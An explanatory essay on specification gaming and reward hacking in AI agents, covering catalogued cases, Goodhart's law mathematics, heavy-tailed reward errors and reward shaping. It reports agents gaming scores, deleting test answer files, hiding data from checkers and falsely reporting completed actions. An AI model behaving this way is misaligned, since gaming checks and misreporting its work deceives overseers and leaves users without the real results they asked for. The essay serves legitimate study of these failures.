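# Specification gaming in learned agents, and whether recording their decisions is a remedy

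## What does it mean for an agent to game its specification?

Specification gaming is behaviour that earns an artificial agent a high score on the objective its designers wrote down, but does not achieve what they wanted. It is mostly a problem of machine learning, because designers there write a way of scoring behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, and a training procedure then searches for whatever scores well. Designers often learn of a trick only after the agent has found it. One proposed remedy is therefore to record what agents do, so that people can find and correct the errors.

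### How an agent learns from a reward

An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a game, a simulated room or a computer with files on it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment changes, and software called the reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. At first the policy acts more or less at random. The training algorithm then adjusts it, making actions more likely after a run that brings in more reward than usual and less likely after a poor run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug by receiving positive rewards for bringing it closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

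In the standard setting, the agent optimises the expected sum of the rewards from every time step, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can therefore learn to do something that earns no reward now if it leads to enough reward later.

Developers train language-model agents in the same way. A language model is a network that generates text, and it can act as an agent when given tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the environments that measure such agents are also used to train them. An automatic grader scores the finished work, and the grade becomes the reward. For programming tasks, the grader can be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code produces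 the right outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes a very simple version. The model earned one reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed the test cases, and another for using the required format, and the developers added the two with equal weight. They did not use neural networks as graders because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders.

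Tests of this kind do not exist for a slide deck or a financial model, so the designers write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a second language model decides which of them the work meets. In the 24 investment-banking tasks that Dücker and colleagues studied, each rubric had between 67 and 128 criteria. Even a long rubric can leave something out, and the grader can misjudge the criteria it includes. In *Veritas*, a paper on systems that improve themselves through repeated grading, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that if the grader has a flaw, the process optimises the flaw instead of the task.

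### A cleaning robot that leaves the floor dirty

Suppose a robot has an hour to clean a room. Ten units of dirt are scattered on the floor, and the robot takes three minutes to drive to each one and suck it up. The designers' intended objective, whether or not anyone has written it down, is a clean floor at the end of the hour. Dirt on a floor is awkward to measure, but a counter in the suction pipe is cheap, so they give the robot one point for each unit that passes the counter. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective.

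A robot that does what the designers intended collects ten units in 30 minutes, scores 10, and stands idle for the rest of the hour because the floor is clean.

Now suppose that the robot can also open its bin. Tipping out the contents takes a minute, and collecting them again takes only a minute per unit because they land in one heap. A second robot collects six units in the first 18 minutes. Then it tips out the six and collects them again, which takes seven minutes and earns six points. It has time for six such rounds, so it scores 6 + (6 × 6) = 42 and leaves the other four units of dirt uncollected.

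Training on the count favours the second robot by a wide margin, and nobody has to program this behaviour. In the random early runs, the bin will sometimes open by accident. Some of those runs will score better than usual, and the algorithm will then make opening the bin more likely.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It differs from reward misspecification, which is a mismatch between the reward and the intended objective that exists before any agent acts. A misspecified reward can be harmless as long as no agent exploits the mismatch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm may end up close to the intended behaviour simply because it misses the intricate solution that a stronger one would find.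 A reward that worked well enough for one agent can therefore fail with a more capable one.

### Where the names come from

Cleaning robots have been the stock example of specification gaming for a while. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "reward hacking" among five practical research problems and illustrates all five with a fictional office robot. The paper suggests that the robot might close its eyes if it earns reward for seeing no mess, or make messes if it earns reward for cleaning them up. The bin-tipping robot is an example of the second behavior.

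Reward hacking has been presented as a generalisation of an older idea, wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The word recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later divided reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

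Krakovna and colleagues used the term "specification gaming" for their collection of around 60 cases. The term covers slightly more than gaming the reward, because they count the choice of training environment as part of the specification too. Most machine-learning papers still use "reward hacking", and Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploited evaluation, including one that a finished model encounters in use. Their own test requires that the action scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend it.

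### Bugs, incompetence, tampering and misgeneralisation

A programming bug is a place where code does not do what its programmer meant. If a bug makes the suction counter add two for every unit, a robot that cleans the room properly scores 20 without gaming anything. In the bin-tipping case, every line of code works as its author meant, and the fault lies in what the designers chose to reward. The distinction blurs when an agent learns to exploit a bug. If the counter misfires only when the robot reverses over the doormat, and the robot spends its hour doing that, the counter has a bug and the robot is gaming it. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the reward was flawed or the environment too loose, and they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers working engineers a rough diagnostic. In reward hacking, the reward rises while the real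 measures of the task do not, whereas a bug in the agent's observations tends to make learning unstable or impossible.

Unlike incompetence, gaming requires a high score. A robot that gets stuck under the sofa in the fourth minute leaves a dirty floor and scores 1, so it isn't gaming. But someone who looks only at the floor may not be able to tell it from a robot that scored 42 by gaming.

A robot would be tampering with its reward if it found the memory cell holding its count and wrote a million into it. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. They exclude mere gaming of a reward function but include interference with the information the function receives, so the robot that closes its eyes would presumably qualify. Other writers use "specification gaming" more broadly. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), for example, calls tampering an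 advanced form of it. The method of gaming still matters for the repair, because a better formula would stop the bin-tipping but wouldn't help if the robot could overwrite the result.

The last of the four, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose the designers reward a clean floor and measure it correctly, but in every training room the dirt lay along the window wall. The robot learns to vacuum along the window wall. In a home where the dirt is by the stove, it drives to the window without difficulty and vacuums a floor that is already clean. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example, in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that lay at the end of each level of a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

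Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term only when the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excludes agents that simply break down. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating negative reward. The reward function was correct throughout and gave the agent a low score, whereas the bin-tipping robot gets a high score from a faulty reward function. An agent can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, if it learns from an imperfect reward and also generalises badly.

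### When the shortcut is welcome

A surprising solution can still be a good one. In 2016, on move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line. Players learn from childhood to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and gaming at the other, and say they know of no objective way to tell the two apart.

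The cleaning robot can fall in the middle of that spectrum. If its designers reward it for a clean floor at the end of the hour, it may learn to keep the floor clean by pushing the kitchen door shut so that the dog cannot bring in mud. An owner who was out all day will think this clever, unlike one who wanted to cook. The robot's action and score are the same in both homes, so we cannot tell from them whether it gamed its task. That depends on what the designers meant by a clean kitchen, and they may never have considered whether people should be able to enter it.

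### What a record adds to a score

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and results in one run. An activity log is the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and the log of a single run is called a transcript. For each run in their dataset, Dücker and colleagues kept every message, tool call and tool response, as well as the files the agent left behind. A log can also include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers.

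For the bin-tipping robot, the first half hour or so of a log might look like this.

| Minutes | Action | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | Collects one unit at each of six places | 6 |
| 19 | Opens bin | 6 |
| 20–25 | Collects six units at one place | 12 |
| 26 | Opens bin | 12 |
| 27–32 | Collects six units at one place | 18 |

The final score of 42 looks like excellent work, but the middle column shows where the points came from. That column lists actions, which are stronger evidence than an agent's own account of its work. Zhang and colleagues describe a booking agent that writes that it has cancelled a reservation when it has not, and only the database shows that the reservation is still there.

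A monitor is a person or program that reads activity logs, live or afterwards, and flags unwanted behaviour. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested a form of monitoring in which designers plant a loophole, watch it, and stop the agent if it exploits it. They added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it.

Correction after the fact is what people do after they find the gaming, such as stopping the run, undoing its effects, repairing the reward or retraining the agent. Here the designers could sweep up the four remaining units and deduct a point for each unit that leaves the bin. Every round of tipping and collecting would then earn 6 − 6 = 0, so the tipping robot would finish with 6 points and the robot that doesn't tip the bin would keep its 10. But the new reward would still give a robot points for knocking over a plant and vacuuming up the soil.

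Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated something close to this robot. The room is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin, and a simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and the sensor registers both the same way. An agent trained on the sensor count alone reached 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei trained a second agent with demonstrations of honest cleaning and with penalties for covering dirt and for ending a run while still carrying it. This agent also reached 23, and it delivered two of the four units of dirt.

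The two agents earn equally good scores, but their action counts differ. The first has two rugs and no deliveries, while the second has no rugs and two deliveries. Osei attributes the second agent's shortfall to clumsy movement near the edges of the grid, which would make it incompetence rather than gaming, although the paper's tally also counts one unit still on board at the end against that agent. The experiment used a single room layout, and Osei had built the loophole and so knew which actions to count. Someone reading the log of a robot with an unfamiliar trick would first have to notice that opening the bin was worth investigating.

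## What do the classic cases show?

The usual reference for such tricks is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, started in April 2018. She began with 30 cases, mostly from other people's lists, and set up a web form for anyone to submit more. By 2020 the collection had grown to around 60, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A public copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a figure of over 70.

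Krakovna checks each submission against the definition of specification gaming, which excludes solutions that are merely surprising or poor. A few entries fit the definition poorly. One concerns the video game Elite Dangerous, whose computer-controlled pilots began attacking players with overpowered weapons, apparently because a networking fault had merged the statistics of different weapons. That sounds like an ordinary bug, since the pilots had no stated objective to game. Another entry describes a key that reappears in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intentional feature. The definition is harder to apply to language models, and Krakovna told AI Impacts that separating gaming from a failure of capability is a judgement call.

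### Rewarding steps along the way

An agent that starts out acting at random will almost never win a boat race, so a reward for winning alone gives it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often reward intermediate steps as well. The video game CoastRunners has such rewards built in. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that their team assumed the score would reflect the obvious goal of finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The team therefore included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill.

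The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

The points for hitting targets came with the game, and nobody at OpenAI had decided that targets mattered. Krakovna and colleagues present the points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that makes a task easier to learn, but Dharna and colleagues note that researchers by convention used the in-game score as the reward. Dharna and colleagues also doubt that the boat would have circled forever on a track with no lagoon, or with the targets in other places. The loophole depended on the map as well as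 the scoring rule, so someone who read only the rule would have missed it.

In the war game StarCraft II, researchers wanted a team of agents to destroy the enemy quickly, but they wrote a faulty reward themselves, one that counted any damage to the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. The agents stopped short of killing Protoss units, let the shields recover, and damaged them again, much as the bin-tipping robot collects the same dirt twice. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, the intended goal was to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. The agents earned points for things like killing monsters and collecting gold, and many high-scoring ones stayed on the early levels to kill monsters. The oldest case of this type on the list is a simulated bicycle from 1998 that rode in circles.

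### Measuring the wrong thing

In a 2017 experiment, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block, because stacking raises that face. Turning the block upside down on the table also raises its bottom face by a full block's height. The agent collected the reward by flipping the block over, which is much easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one.

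According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that its bottom face lines up with the blue block's top face. Each condition is obvious once written down, but they point out that it is easy to miss one.

Krcah had made almost the same error in 2008, while breeding simulated creatures to jump. His program scored each creature by the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over, which swung that block into the air without a jump. In both experiments, the designers chose a part because it started at the bottom and measured how high it went.

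### A human judge with one camera

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested a method that used human feedback. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the software inferred a reward from these choices.

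In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. The person saw the scene from a single viewpoint, where a hand between the camera and the object looked as if it were holding the object. The agent learned to hover there instead of gripping the object. The team then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and reported that this fixed the problem.

Clips of a well-placed hand won comparisons, whatever the reason for the placement, and training made that placement more common. The agent didn't need to represent the person or what the person believed. The entry for this case in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a hand that "pretends" to grasp, but the result can be explained without pretence.

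A learned reward can also go wrong when the human judgements are sound, because the software has to generalise from a limited number of them. In a 2018 experiment with the Atari detective game Private Eye, the software learned to reward actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't. Krakovna and colleagues say that people can correct errors like this one if they keep giving feedback.

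### Exploiting a simulator

Many of the older cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which start with a population of random designs, score each one with a "fitness function", and breed the next generation from the high scorers. The fitness function plays the same role as a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use these algorithms.

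In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed and expected them to walk or crawl. Some twitched instead, accumulating small errors in the physics simulation until they moved unrealistically fast. Others clapped body parts together and gained free energy from a fault in how the simulator handled collisions. Still others grew very tall and fell over, which made them briefly fast. These tall creatures exploited no fault, because real towers fall the same way. Nearly 20 years later, soft robots that Cheney and colleagues evolved sank into the floor between time steps of the simulation, and the force that pushed them back out gave them free energy.

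David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) wanted an agent that could dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, but trained it only in an imitation of the game produced by neural networks. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short code, and another learned to predict the next code from the current one. In some early runs, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear, which doesn't happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the agent could read the predicting network's internal state, which made it easy to find situations where the predictions were wrong. A policy that depends on those situations scores well in the imitation but usually fails in the real game.

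Repairs to a simulator can lead to further exploits. Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground that at first had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers fenced the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. The seekers later learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

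Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs, because the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. Their example is a traffic system whose designers assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. An agent that improved the traffic figures through such a hole would be exploiting a false assumption, as the twitching creatures did.

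### Corrupting the test or the score

GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software by mutating the code and keeping the versions that pass a set of tests. Westley Weimer described two of its odder repairs in 2013. In the first, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In the second, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's repair deleted that file and produced no output, so the two matched.

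Both repairs passed their tests, but neither program worked. A stricter check, such as one that also counts the items, would have caught the empty list. Deleting the answers damaged the test itself, which is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it.

In another case, digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, evolved to pass a test without altering it. A researcher wanted to keep them from replicating faster over time. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The surviving organisms replicated slowly in the test environment and quickly elsewhere. He then randomised the test inputs so that they no longer distinguished the test environment from the main one. The next survivors performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so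 some of them passed the test by chance.

The oldest case on the list is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to discover useful heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko rated each heuristic by how much it contributed to valuable results, so it could rely more on the good ones. One heuristic got a top rating by doing nothing but adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another heuristic produced something valuable. The programmers fixed this by moving part of the code to an area that heuristics could not change.

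### How well documented are the cases?

The people who ran the boat, hand and Doom experiments published accounts of them soon afterwards. Weimer wrote up the GenProg repairs and also co-wrote the paper by Lehman and colleagues. The account of the StarCraft shields comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work and sent his recollection to Dharna and colleagues for their 2026 collection. The list's source for the Eurisko heuristic is a 1984 article by Johnson, although Lenat had published his own paper on the program a year earlier.

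Some entries rest on much less.

| Entry | What earned a high score | What happened | Source on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Speed, without pressing the bumper sensors | It drove backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back | A tweet |
| Image classifier | Correct labels | It worked out the labels from where the files lay on the hard drive | A comment on a web forum |
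| Ceiling creature | Average height during the run | It escaped the simulated room through a physics bug | A YouTube video |
| Walking robot | Moving forward | It hooked one leg into the other and slid | A YouTube video |

The videos at least show the behaviour, while the vacuum cleaner and image classifier stories rest on only one person's word. The better-documented cases make all four stories plausible, but none of the four adds much evidence.

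Much of the material is informal, Lehman and colleagues explain, because researchers tend to treat a result like this as a nuisance, fix the bug and rerun the experiment. A surprise also doesn't fit easily into the objective style of a scientific paper. The stories spread by word of mouth, and details got lost or distorted. To make their collection more reliable, Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts and made the people involved co-authors.

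### What the catalogue can prove

*Specification Gaming Examples* is strong evidence that gaming happens under very different conditions and isn't limited to one algorithm or one generation of it. Its dated entries run from 1983 to 2021 and include evolved circuits, reinforcement learning in video games, rewards learned from human judgement, and an image-translation network that learned without any agent acting in a world. Later collections add language-model agents.

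Different algorithms sometimes arrive at the same trick. An evolutionary method made a six-legged robot flip onto its back and move without its feet touching the ground. Years later, Batra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid. They believed a gait with no foot contact was impossible, and they removed the rule that normally ends a run when the robot falls. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips with its feet in the air.

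Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of these cases, because many specialists would have had to be careless. It is easier to blame the designers in a single case, such as the Lego reward, which does look silly after the fact. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know about it, but the number of cases is a better answer to the charge of carelessness.

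The catalogue can't show how often gaming happens. Seventy cases could come from 700 training runs or from seven million, and nobody counted the runs in which the agent did what its designers wanted. Editors ask for failures and then choose the most striking ones. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions for 32 places and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues write that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes. That expectation may well be right, but 26 selected anecdotes can't show that most reward functions have them.

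The collections also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some cases two or three times. At least 14 of the 62 entries in the copy of Krakovna's list come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who organised that collection, also worked with Krakovna on the 2026 one. Ten of the 26 stories in the 2026 collection had already appeared in print or in interviews.

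Other biases lead to undercounting. Lehman and colleagues report that most surprising results in digital evolution were never published, so the true number of cases must be larger than any list shows. The lists also include only gaming that somebody noticed. A boat on fire in a lagoon is easy to notice, but a policy that earned a few extra points from a loophole and otherwise raced normally could have passed for a good racer. AI Impacts reports that Krakovna considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, and she is surely right that it occurs. To show that it is common or becoming more common, someone would have to count cases across a fixed set of tasks.

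### How people noticed

In several cases the score gave the researchers no reason to check what the agents were doing. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft agents, told Dharna and colleagues about an early experiment in which rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents were running out of the area in which the software let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought the battle for them.

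Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) tried to use an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that usually set the frequency. The best circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping about. The circuit was acting as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals were stable for the two milliseconds over which the program measured them, which was enough to earn the score.

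A programmer named Whidden rewarded an agent in the game Pokémon Red for reaching screens it hadn't seen before, to make it explore. It quickly left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, because the animated water, flowers and people there kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map.

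These discoveries are the best argument in the catalogue for recording what agents do. In the StarCraft and oscillator cases the score was high or rising, and anyone who saw only the score would have approved both. But looking at behaviour isn't always enough. The people who judged the simulated hand watched it the whole time, but only from an angle where hovering looked like grasping.

CycleGAN, an image-translation network, was trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again, and its training rewarded a close match between the original photograph and the reconstruction. A street map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph, so the network hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people can't see. Someone who checked only the maps would have found nothing wrong with them. Chu and colleagues (2017) found black dots on a white roof in the original photograph,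 plain grey in the same place on the map, and the dots again in the reconstruction.

People can also notice gaming without knowing how it works. Dennis and colleagues trained two agents to control a simulated robot, along with a third network that chose what forces to apply to it. The third network earned reward when one particular agent outscored the other, and it was supposed to do this by finding tasks that were difficult but possible. Instead, it appeared to apply much stronger forces when the agent meant to lose was controlling the robot than when the other agent was. The researchers suspected that it could tell the two agents apart by the situations each tended to reach, but they never fully worked out how it did so.

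## Why does a reasonable proxy fail when it is optimised?

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, quotes his original wording. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

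In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each. One of the four, regressional Goodhart, occurs because the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. For example, if a basketball team drafts players on height alone, its tallest recruits will seldom be its best.

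Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Longer answers from a language model may be better up to a point, but a reward learned from ordinary answers can keep favouring length well past that point. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives both examples. The flipped Lego block is also a causal case, because stacking a block raises its bottom face, but flipping the block raises that face without stacking it.

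Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

### The best of a thousand

To work through the regressional case, suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. Values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

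Gao and colleagues give the formula for what a candidate with a given score is worth on average. With both means at zero, it is

value = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so the top candidate is worth about 2.3. Someone who could see the true values would have picked a candidate worth 3.2. If the error had a variance of 3, the top score would rise to about 6.5, but the candidate with that score would be worth 1.6.

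*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because we can use Bayesian statistics to work out how far to discount a score. But halving every score leaves the candidates in the same order, so the discount keeps us from being disappointed by the winner but doesn't help us find a better one.

Searching more candidates still helps. With a million candidates, the top score averages about 6.9 and the winner's true value averages about 3.4. Under these assumptions, the proxy overstates the true value, but a higher score always means a higher expected value. The boat that circled in the lagoon raced far worse than a boat with a lower score would have, so regressional Goodhart cannot fully explain its failure.

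### When a few errors are enormous

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are almost impossible. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1 in x², for any x above 1, and that the true values are unchanged. Then one candidate in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100.

The largest of 1,000 such errors has a median of about 38, while the largest true value is still only about 3.2. The candidate with the highest proxy score therefore wins because of its error, and its true value averages about 0.1, hardly more than that of a candidate picked at random. With a million candidates, that average falls below 0.01, so with these errors, more search makes the choice worse.

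*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws the same contrast in general terms. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the top scores go with lower true values.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what such errors do to a standard safeguard in training language models. Developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on it, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

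KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x, and Q(x) is the same probability for the original model. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the original rarely produces.

With the 1-in-x² errors, a model can gain a lot of reward while incurring little of this penalty. Suppose it behaves as before, except that one time in 1,000 it produces an output with an error above 10,000. The original model did so only once in 100 million times. The change raises the average reward by about 20 without making the outputs any better. It raises the KL divergence by only about 0.01, because the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities is large for just one output in 1,000.

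Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy like this exists for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, however high the required reward and however small the allowed divergence. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a policy, which they say depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit. This can fail if the errors are not independent of true value. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any error, so the highest scores go to mediocre outputs.

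Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's distribution on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would rate unusually highly. A model that used the best of these one time in 100 would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward for a KL divergence of about 13.

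That is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. It is weaker evidence about the errors of other graders, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A designer could also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can itself misspecify the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

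### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. To help it learn, they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. They didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle starts 100 metres from its goal and earns one point for each metre of progress. If it rides straight there, it earns 100 points. If it rides in a circle that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back, it earns 10 points a lap, because it loses no points for moving away. After 11 laps it has 110 points, and it can keep circling for as long as the run lasts.

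Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general repair in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designers choose a potential Φ(s), which is a number for every state s, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies its rewards by γ once for every step it has to wait for them. Take γ = 1 first, and let the bicycle ride through states s₀, s₁ and s₂ and back to s₀. The extra rewards add up to

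[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero however long the loop is. In the example, the agent earns 10 points on the way out and loses them on the way back.

With γ below 1, the sum over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential stays within bounds, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy collects the same extra total, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. In a task that ends, this holds only if the potential is zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

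The repair for the bin-tipping robot follows the same principle. It deducts a point for each unit of dirt that leaves the bin, so the potential is the number of units in the bin. But shaping only keeps the bonus from changing which behaviour the original reward favours, so it wouldn't have helped with the boat race, where the points for hitting targets were themselves the reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related mistake, in which designers give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the intermediate step permanently.

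### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Designers often reward something they want and forget other things they also want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world in which people value every attribute, but the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can't raise all of them indefinitely.

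Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The table shows how this system changes from an illustrative starting point with high diversity and well-being.

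| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
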